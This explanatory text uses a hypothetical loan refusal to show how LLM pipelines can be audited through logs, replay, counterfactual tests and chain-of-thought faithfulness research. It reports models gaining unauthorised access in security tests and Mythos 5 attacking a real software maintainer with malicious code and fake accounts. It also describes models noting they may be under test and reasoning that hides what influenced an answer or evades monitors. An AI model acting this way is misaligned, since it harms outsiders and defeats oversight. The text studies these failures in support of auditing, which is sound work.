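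The evidence existed on both sides. The police found the tip in the site's records once they knew to look, and Anthropic could supply the date, the model and the task. But on the police side, the spam filter had kept the tip from anyone who might have questioned it. On Anthropic's side, the run may not have looked like a failure. The model was asked to do something on a web page, it did so, and the site accepted the form. An alarm triggered by errors or long delays would not have gone off, just as it would not have for the €1,900.

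Somebody has to search the records with the right question in mind to find such a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard that was for a more serious kind of case, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. To work quickly, it had relied on AI agents to search, and they missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts for the evaluation group METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

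Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The two stages make a search of this size practical, but reviewers will never see a transcript that contains none of the signs on the first stage's list. The question reviewers are asked matters just as much. A reviewer looking for break-ins could read a transcript in which a false tip was sent through a public form and correctly report no break-in, without mentioning the tip.

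These four incidents also show that a backward search can lead outside the run. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An auditor who read only the prompt would conclude that the run could not have harmed anything outside the simulation. The error was in the network settings, which no step of the run had produced, so the formula for the decisive step could not select it. An investigator needs a record of the environment, including which networks and systems the agent could reach, as well as a record of each step. If every run's record had included a field for this, Anthropic could have listed the relevant transcripts with ordinary code.

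Keeping the log solves only part of the bank's problem, because nobody had a reason to open the run until the applicant complained. Some checks take so little computation that the bank can apply them to every run as it finishes. If the applicant had entered €3,100 on the application form, a single line of code comparing that figure with step 1's output could have stopped the refusal before the letter went out.

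The bank could also have a model read every run, as Anthropic did in its second stage, but when errors are rare, many of the flagged runs will be false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million runs contain an error, and the model flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the sound runs. It then flags 900 runs with errors and 9,990 without, so only about one flagged run in twelve contains an error. That may be acceptable for refused loans, where each error hurts someone, if the bank has the staff to check nearly 11,000 runs.

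Every review needs its own log entry with the date, the runs it covered and the question it was meant to answer. When the applicant complains, the bank can then see whether anyone had already checked the €1,900 and, if so, why they let it pass.

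## Running a recorded pipeline again

The auditor has to rerun part of the pipeline to find out whether the correct income would have changed the outcome. Developers call this replay, but they also use the word for viewing an old run and for rerunning the code without calling the model.

### Three things called replay

| Kind of replay | What runs | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Nothing; a viewer shows the records in order | What each step received and produced |
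| Harness replay | The harness, with the recorded model and tool responses | Whether the code builds contexts and handles responses as the log shows |
| Fresh call | The model, with the recorded context or a changed one | How the model tends to respond |

Displaying the run was enough to find the €1,900. It can't show whether the code or the model would do the same thing again.

In a harness replay, the harness runs as usual, but instead of calling the model or a tool, it gets the recorded response from the replay software. The auditor can then compare the hash of each context the harness builds with the hash in the log. If the log lists all the payslips for step 1 but the replayed harness leaves one out, either the log is wrong or the bank has replayed a different version of the code. The harness also needs the recorded date and time, or any context that includes them will have a different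 hash.

The bank can use the same method to test a repair. If its developers add a check that compares the income on the form with the income from step 1, the replay should now stop before step 4. But a recorded response is valid only for the context that produced it. If the developers reword the prompt for step 3, they need to call the model again, because the recorded "refuse" was a response to the old wording.

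Before making new calls, the bank has to disconnect the mailing service, or the applicant could receive a second refusal letter. Each call also sends the applicant's data to the vendor again.

### Why the same request can get a different answer

The same request often produces different text when it is run again, even at temperature zero. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most likely one, so the text should be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why it often varies.

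The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,234 rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

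Thinking Machines showed that unpredictable finishing times among the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) are not the main reason the order varies, contrary to a common theory. The calculations that produce a model's answer don't normally depend on which core finishes first, and repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from many customers together, in batches. The programs that run on the GPU, called kernels, split long sums into parts, and the fastest way to split them depends on the size of the batch. A busy server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order from a quiet one. The number of other requests can affect the rounding this way, though their content doesn't enter the answer. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) add in *Vosti* that servers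 may split a long prompt differently or reuse stored results from an earlier request.

These differences are tiny, and most have no effect on the text. They matter when two tokens are almost equally likely, because rounding can then change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs can also change the answer. The effect was strongest in models that write out long reasoning, where an early difference can affect more of the text that follows.

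A rerun with the same seed can still produce different output. The seed fixes the random numbers used to pick tokens, but not the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the seed yields 0.500, and the software picks "refuse" if that number is below the token's probability and "grant" otherwise. If rounding moves the probability of "refuse" from 0.501 to 0.499, the same seed now produces "grant". At temperature zero there is no random choice, so the seed has no effect.

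### One thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Step 3 of the loan run returns only a few words, so its outputs have less text in which to diverge, but a difference in one token could still change the result for a borderline application.

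The company then replaced the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were now identical.

Its speed test used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first batch-invariant version took 55. An improved kernel for one part of the calculation cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60 per cent longer than the standard software took.

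### What reproducible inference offers an auditor

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now have modes based on this idea. vLLM's mode supports many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors. But turning on such a mode doesn't guarantee identical results. Qin and colleagues tested two configurations of each program while varying the batch, how prompts were split and how stored results were reused. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category of test. The tests compared the model's raw scores bit by bit, so some of these mismatches would not have changed the text.

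The modes are also slow. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that they took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long, because it keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the choices between them that would otherwise depend on the batch. With the standard settings, however, when they changed only the load on SGLang, its answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5 per cent) changed.

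Making one customer's request reproducible can slow down everyone else's. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed deterministic treatment cut the whole batch's throughput by 56 per cent. *BlockLock* (2026) avoids special kernels by fixing the batch's size and shape for the runs someone wants to compare.

None of these methods can recreate a run that took place without them. If the bank turns on a deterministic mode only for the audit, the replays will match one another but may still differ from the recorded run. To reproduce that run, the bank must have had the mode on in November and must use the same model, software and hardware for the replay.

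If a bank had done this, exact replay would be a strong check on its log. The auditor could run the logged payslips through step 1 again and see whether €1,900 came out. If someone had altered the logged output, the auditor would see the mismatch even if nobody else had kept a copy.

A bank that uses a vendor's model can't make its output reproducible by itself, because the vendor controls the batches, kernels and hardware. Setting the temperature or seed in the request doesn't hold any of these constant. Unless the vendor promises reproducible output and specifies the conditions for it, the bank should treat each fresh call as a new sample of the model's behaviour.

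### When the model or the data have changed

A log can last longer than the model it describes. If the bank keeps its records for three years and the vendor retires the model after 18 months, the auditor can read the refused applicant's run for all three years but can call the original model again only during the first 18 months. Running step 3 on the successor model would show whether today's pipeline would treat the application differently, but not how the old model tended to treat it.

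The bank can archive an open-weight model's file together with the software that ran it. If it uses a vendor's model, then before the vendor retires that model, the bank has to run any tests it may need later and keep the results. For the loan pipeline, these tests could include swapping incomes and postcodes on a sample of old applications.

The vendor can update the model, or replace the software or hardware that runs it, without changing the model's name. The logged name would not reveal such a change. To help detect one, the bank could send the same few hundred test applications every month. If the refusal rate shifted by more than chance would explain, the bank would have reason to ask the vendor what had changed.

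Tools cause a similar problem because their data change. If the applicant has since taken out another loan, a credit register will return different debts today. The replay should therefore use the recorded tool results, which works well in a fixed chain. But an agent may request something that the original run never looked up, so the log won't contain a result for it. The bank would then have to simulate the tool, and the replay's outcome would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

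### Changing only the postcode

An auditor can test a hypothesis about what caused an output by making new calls to the model. The auditor changes one input, leaves the rest of the context as logged, and checks whether the output changes. Each version needs more than one call because the answers vary. The logged call used temperature 0, where most repeats would agree and a moderate influence could go unnoticed, so the auditor runs these tests at temperature 1. The results below are invented.

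The auditor first corrects the income in the context of step 3, replacing €1,900 with €3,100, and runs the step 200 times. If every run recommends granting the loan, the 95 per cent upper bound on the refusal rate is about 1.5 per cent (3 divided by 200). The bank would then have good reason to tell the applicant that the misread payslip led to the refusal.

Testing the postcode's effect takes more care. Suppose the lending rules leave some discretion at an income of €1,900, so the model doesn't always refuse. The auditor restores that income and runs step 3 another 200 times with the applicant's postcode and 200 times with one from a wealthier area.

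| Postcode on the form | Runs | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| One from a wealthier area | 200 | 96 | 48% |

The difference is 14 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from test to test, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 4 to 24 points. It excludes zero, which is good evidence that the postcode affects the recommendation. The interval is wide, though, and the auditor would need four times as many runs to halve it.

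If the auditor swaps the postcode on a form that also names the town, the new postcode should belong to the same town. Otherwise, the contradiction itself could affect the answer. The auditor should also alternate between the two versions of the form, so that if the vendor changes something halfway through, both are affected equally.

This result describes the model's tendency. It doesn't establish the cause of the one recorded refusal, because the model also refused in 48 per cent of the runs with the other postcode. Taken at face value, the figures imply that at least 14 of every 62 refusals, or 23 per cent, depended on the postcode, but they can't show whether this applicant's refusal was one of them. The result also covers only one application, run at temperature 1. To find out whether the pipeline disadvantages an area in general, the bank would have to swap postcodes on many applications,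 using its production settings.

### Testing a suspected step

Replay can also help with failure attribution. Chen and colleagues tried it on the failed runs in TraceElephant, their benchmark of full traces. A model first read the trace and listed up to three suspect steps, giving a reason for each and describing what the step should have produced. The software then replayed the run up to a suspect step and changed that step's input to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake. The model checked whether the next three steps went as expected.

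As a result, the share of correctly identified steps rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or about seven more of the 220 runs. Without the correct answer to the task, the gain was only 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy in naming the component hardly changed.

The modest gain may partly reflect the design of the test. The replays stopped long before it was clear whether the corrected run would succeed, although the benchmark's definition of the decisive step depends on that. Chen and colleagues chose the short window because chance differences build up in longer replays, and they present the method only as a test of local responsibility. The changed input also contains a hint, which may help an agent at almost any step, including one that didn't cause the failure.

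### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

Another use of replay followed a security incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. The model went beyond the exercise and targeted the maintainer of a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press for the code to be accepted. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

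During the incident, the model had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It may therefore have attacked because it lacked evidence that they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this hypothesis by changing what the model had been told.

The researchers cut the recorded run just before the model submitted the malicious code and condensed the earlier history into a summary, as the original harness did in long runs. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who wasn't part of the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. At each of nine levels of clarification, they let the model continue 25 times, for up to 50 turns each time. A simulator without internet access invented the tool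 responses, based on information in the original transcripts.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample even with all 16 clarifications, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers instead asked the model directly, about four clarifications in the summary were enough for it to usually answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications reduced the attacks to three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

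None of these versions reproduced the exact context the model had in July. The original summary called real people "personas", and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such words with neutral ones in every version, including the one without clarifications. This made the comparison between versions cleaner. They also note that an instruction about scope would normally appear in the system instructions or the user's request, where it might have had a different effect.

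When the same replay was run with other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but the other six models in the main comparison often did, in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. The good result for Opus 5.5 is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, and a model can behave differently when a replay looks like a replay.

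The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios with other hacking exercises to find out whether the problem was limited to one transcript. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of the runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The rates for the other six models ranged from 0 to 8 per cent.

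## What the logs cannot show about the model's reasoning

The log shows that the postcode was in step 3's context but not whether it affected the refusal. Replaying the step with different postcodes measures only the model's general tendency. To learn why this applicant was refused, the bank might want the model to output an explanation.

The record contains one reason for the refusal, "income too low". The model generated it token by token, as it did the word "refuse", and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reason matches what led to the refusal. In this run, the model wrote the reason after the recommendation, so the written reason can't have influenced the recommendation.

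Many models write a chain of thought, which is text that works through the problem, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model takes it in as it continues writing, but it may not reflect what actually produced the answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately it does so. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful and a different kind of test for each.

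| Failure | How it might look in step 3 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The postcode settles the matter, and the model then writes a paragraph about income | Add a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the text mentions it |
| Scaffolding | Writing the text helps the model reach its answer, but the words don't describe the calculation | Shorten or alter the text, and check whether the answer changes |
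| Hidden content | The choice or order of words carries information that a reader wouldn't notice | Reword the text, and check whether the model does worse |

No single test detects all three, so a good score on one of them doesn't establish that a model's reasoning is faithful.

Asking for reasons later doesn't help much either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary between runs on the same input. If the auditor asks in December for an explanation of step 3, the explanation will come from a new run, not the one in the logs. Asking for explanations can also make a model's answers less accurate, so a bank that adds this request to a working pipeline should test the pipeline again.

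### Tests with planted hints

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that later researchers have used widely. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes its answer, say B. The researcher then asks again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. The score is

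faithfulness = (switches where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

In a case much closer to the postcode example, the same researchers found that models gave answers biased against certain demographic groups and justified them with reasoning that never mentioned the bias.

In April 2025, Anthropic applied the method to two models that write out long reasoning, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or invented metadata containing the answer, and others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rate was 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

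In this test, the unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity didn't explain the omissions. A reader would have been wrong to take a long, careful rationale as a sign of honesty.

Anthropic also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. In an illustrative example, a hint wrongly points to fish as the answer to a medical question about what increases cancer risk, and the model writes a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

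Those figures are out of date. Researchers have since failed to reproduce the result for R1, and the score depends a good deal on which model judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The tasks were also artificial and, as Anthropic acknowledged, easy enough for the models to do without writing out any reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. A model's calculation is spread over many parts of a network, so any short account of it has to leave things out. A chain of thought that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. When they ran the test on three small open models, at least 80 per cent of the cases counted as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20 per cent of the time, so the reasoning had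 influenced some answers even though it omitted the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. One model mentioned the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90 per cent of the questions. Extra attempts hardly increased mentions of hints given through hidden metadata or a visual marker. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is selective reporting.

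The objection is fair about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help an auditor much. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its attempts would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but the bank's log contains only one attempt. A rationale that omits the postcode would also mislead the applicant as badly as a false one.

### What newer models reveal

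The hint test yields evidence only when a model follows a hint. Newer models do this less often, especially when the hint is wrong, so the test has become harder to use. Anthropic's models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5 still follow some hints, so the company was too pessimistic when it wrote, at that model's release, that it had no workable test of faithfulness left.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure something else, namely whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Each of 18 models received short descriptions and answered a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. It also explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would answer in a similar case that differed in at most two features. They made one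 prediction without the explanation and one with it. If *a*₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *a*₁ the share with it, the gain is

(*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

For example, explanations that raised the share from 70 to 79 per cent would remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 36.5 per cent, so every model's explanations contained useful information.

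Much of that information didn't depend on the model's self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and about nine-tenths of the gain remained. The models' own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Similarly, a loan officer who had seen only the application and the refusal might also write "income too low".

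Some explanations made predictions of the model's behaviour worse. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, including 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were exchanged, it swerved, although anyone relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

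In the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when the second person differed in sex, race or age, which is encouraging for the bank. They were more common when education or occupation changed, which suggests that the models mainly had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts, rather than hiding a bias. But the task didn't involve postcodes or lending, and the gain is an average over thousands of cases. Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not give enough assurance where every case matters.

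Misleading reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents rare cases on naturally worded questions and concludes that reasoning text is better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases where the text makes no false statement but omits so much that a reader couldn't have predicted the model's action from it.

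An auditor can apply the same rule to step 3. If the reasoning logged there contained the sentence "many borrowers in this area default", the bank should investigate at once. Not finding such a sentence would be only weak evidence that the postcode had no influence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought gave a second model less information about Astra's behaviour than the previous model's chain of thought gave about that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that opinion. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. An auditor should therefore keep both the reasoning and the final answer and compare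 them.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and Sol 16.1 per cent. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, which asked for a historical official's name. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and its answer was correct. A log of that call would contain a full chain of thought but no information about how the model reached the answer.

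In most of these tests, OpenAI told the model to evade or obscure. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside unrelated text when a task was hard enough to require reasoning. It considers Astra better behaved overall than Sol.

Other developers report mixed evidence. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning remains legible. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its internal tests, but less of it in its more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so a bank can't rank vendors by comparing their published scores. None of the three reports a set of tests that covers every way reasoning can be unfaithful.

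### Reasoning that the customer never receives

A bank that wants to log the chain of thought often can't get it. For their newest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually return a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. A vendor may also return the original in encrypted form, which only the vendor can read. The harness can send the encrypted block back with the next request so the model can continue from it.

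Davies and Bearman give two reasons for this secrecy and accept both as legitimate. Competitors could use the original reasoning to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give access to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators who work inside the company. Several developers have already shared original reasoning with METR for a risk assessment. An auditor working for one bank would probably not qualify.

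A summary of the model's reasoning can also leave out content the auditor needs. Suppose the original reasoning in step 3 ran to 800 words and included one remark about the applicant's neighbourhood, while the summary read "Compared the applicant's income with the lending rules". The summary could be accurate, but the auditor would still miss the remark about the neighbourhood. The bank can check the harness's summaries of long conversations against the original text, but it can't check this summary because it never had the original reasoning.

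The bank should therefore log the summary under a name that identifies it as a summary, along with any encrypted block and, if the vendor reports it, the number of reasoning tokens. When the token count is large and the summary is one line, the auditor can at least see how much text is missing. The encrypted block could become useful if a court or supervisor persuaded the vendor to decrypt it and the vendor still had the key.

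Studies of faithfulness don't fully apply to these summaries. If a study finds that a model's original reasoning mentions an influence 40 per cent of the time, the summary may mention it less often. A bank that needs the original text can get it by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though that text may still be unfaithful.

### When the model has to write to think

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* offers the strongest defence of reasoning text. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model can use a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion, without writing it down, so the hint's absence from the text reveals little about harder tasks. If a task is too complex for the model to do without writing, some trace of the work should appear in the chain of thought.

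METR tested this on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. It replaced multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve and whose answers they couldn't easily guess, then supplied clues of varying difficulty. A model that answered correctly must therefore have used the clue. One clue was a note in a software log that gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

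In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed its working, and those three may have been mislabeled. METR's standard here was looser than Anthropic's. A model could pass by writing that it had dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then working its way to the clue's answer, because a reader could still follow the calculation. When METR required the model to acknowledge the clue, the results were unreliable even for complex clues.

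METR also had a model read the reasoning and judge whether the model that wrote it had solved the problem or used a clue. The judge caught 99.3 per cent of clue use and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of runs without a clue. It did almost as well with clues simple enough to use with little reasoning.

That is good evidence for a bank worried about complicated misconduct, such as an agent planning over many steps to get around an approval. It applies less well to the postcode, because a model can associate an area with poverty without writing anything down, much as it can use a professor's opinion. METR's detector also had an easier task than the bank's auditor. A correct answer after a page of failed mathematics looks suspicious, but a refusal after a paragraph about low income looks normal whether or not the postcode changed the decision.

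The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". METR's argument may remain correct but apply to fewer steps in a typical pipeline.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, only part of that text may affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open-weight models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. They kept only runs in which the reasoning had helped. The model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the reasoning ended. A Gemma model typically settled on its answer after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

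To check that the text after the point of commitment did not affect the answer, they altered a fifth of the numbers in it, and gpt-oss-20b kept its answer 95 per cent of the time. When they instead altered a fifth of the numbers before that point and discarded the rest of the text, it kept its answer only 61 per cent of the time. The text after the point of commitment often contained doubts and rechecks, so a sentence such as "let me verify the income again" in the log of step 3 is poor evidence that any verification took place, and an auditor shouldn't count it as a control.

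### Whether smaller steps help

Developers could also divide the work so finely that each call has little room for hidden influences. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of answering 1,200 questions with an early Claude model. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it split the question into subquestions and answered them all in one context. In the third, the harness sent each subquestion to the model in a fresh context, then gave it the answers for a final decision.

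| Method | Correct answers | Answer changed when the reasoning contained planted mistakes | Accuracy lost to misleading cues in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 3.6 points |

Answering the subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points and removed most of the effect of the misleading cues. When the subquestions shared a single context, the cues influenced answers more than they did with an ordinary chain of thought. The protection therefore seems to come from what the harness leaves out of each call, rather than from dividing the reasoning into questions and answers.

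Limiting what each call receives suits an audit, because a complete log can rule out direct influence from anything the harness left out of a call. Suppose the lending rules require permanent employment. The bank could send one call only the employment contract and the relevant rule, and ask whether the contract counts as permanent. If that context contains no postcode or address, the auditor can rule out their direct influence on the answer without trusting the model's account of its reasoning.

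The final call is the weak point. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' method, that call received the original question again, which could reintroduce a bias. The model could also ignore the answers from the earlier calls.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in *Breaking the Chain*, a study of models that fill in a checklist or similar structure before they decide. They chose tasks in which the structure fully determines the right decision, such as a chemistry grade that follows from the points on a marking sheet. They then edited the structure and asked for the decision again. A model that worked from the marking sheet would change the grade to match.

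Across 12 open-weight models, decisions often matched the models' own checklists but then failed to follow edits to them. In fact-checking, an average of 72 per cent of decisions matched the original checklist, but only 49 per cent of cases matched both before and after an edit. The largest model did worst on a programming task, in which it had to trace a short program step by step and state the result. The corresponding figures were 74 and 16 per cent. The model apparently worked out the result directly from the program and made little use of its trace.

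Models were also more likely to follow an edit that made a correct structure wrong than one that corrected a mistake. This is a problem for human oversight. If the loan officer noticed the misread payslip, changed €1,900 to €3,100 in a checklist and asked for a new recommendation, the model might still recommend refusing the loan.

Telling the models to treat the edited structure as the ultimate truth helped in some tasks and hurt in others. A much simpler change was to have the model pass the checklist to a small program that calculated the decision. The gap between agreement before and after an edit then fell below three percentage points in most combinations of model and task.

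The study used moderate-sized models, and Somov and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in those that had it, so the exact figures may not hold for a vendor's best model. The remedy doesn't depend on those figures. In the loan pipeline, step 3 could fill in a few items, such as whether the employment is permanent and whether the income reaches the minimum, and ordinary code could turn them into "grant" or "refuse". The auditor could then read the code to see exactly why those items led to that decision.

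The gap gets smaller and easier to locate, but the log still can't show why the model marked an item "no". If an item asked for something vague, such as "stable circumstances", the postcode could influence the answer, and the code would pass that influence on. The bank would gain most from items that a person can check against a document. It would also lose some of the flexibility for which it presumably chose a language model.

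### Evidence from inside the model

While a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. These are part of the calculation, so in principle they could reveal influences that the written reasoning omits. They are hard to interpret because they have no labels.

One approach translates the model's internal states into words. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a tool that estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to produce, and apply it at several layers and points in the reasoning. They compare faithful and unfaithful answers to the same question and find words whose internal traces differ between the two groups. A simple classifier then uses those traces to judge whether new cases are faithful.

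The measure, balanced accuracy, averages the shares of faithful and unfaithful cases that the method labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. On five sets of questions, the method averaged 0.749 for a Qwen model and 0.737 for a Llama model. A language model that judged only the written reasoning averaged about 0.58 on the Qwen cases. Looking inside the model helped, but if half the cases were unfaithful, the method would still mislabel about one in four, so a bank could not rely on it to tell an applicant that the postcode had played no role.

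Scalena and colleagues had more success with a narrower question, training a classifier on activations to detect when the answer had settled. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the classifier detected that point within two sentences in 92 per cent of cases, and for the Gemma model in 62 per cent. If a log marked this point, an auditor would know to give less weight to the text after it.

*Would this change your answer?*, however, found that interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did not improve on reading the transcript, even for a Qwen model that wrote out its reasoning. One likely explanation is that the visible reasoning already gave the reader much of the useful information. Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it suggests that their gains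 may not carry over to ordinary questions about why a model acted as it did.

Translating activations into words also wouldn't show what caused the output. Suppose a tool produced words such as "poor" and "risk" while step 3 was processing the postcode. That would suggest that the model had associated the postcode with poverty and risk, but it wouldn't establish that the association changed the recommendation, just as the presence of the postcode in the context doesn't establish that the postcode did. To test that, someone would have to alter the internal state and check whether the output changed.

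All of this requires an open-weight model. If the bank keeps the exact context and an archived copy of the model, it can recalculate the activations later, apart from small rounding differences, and examine them with whatever tools exist by then. It therefore doesn't need to store the activations during the run. In a model with 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, the main activations for a 2,000-token context take about 590 megabytes, while the text takes about 8 kilobytes.
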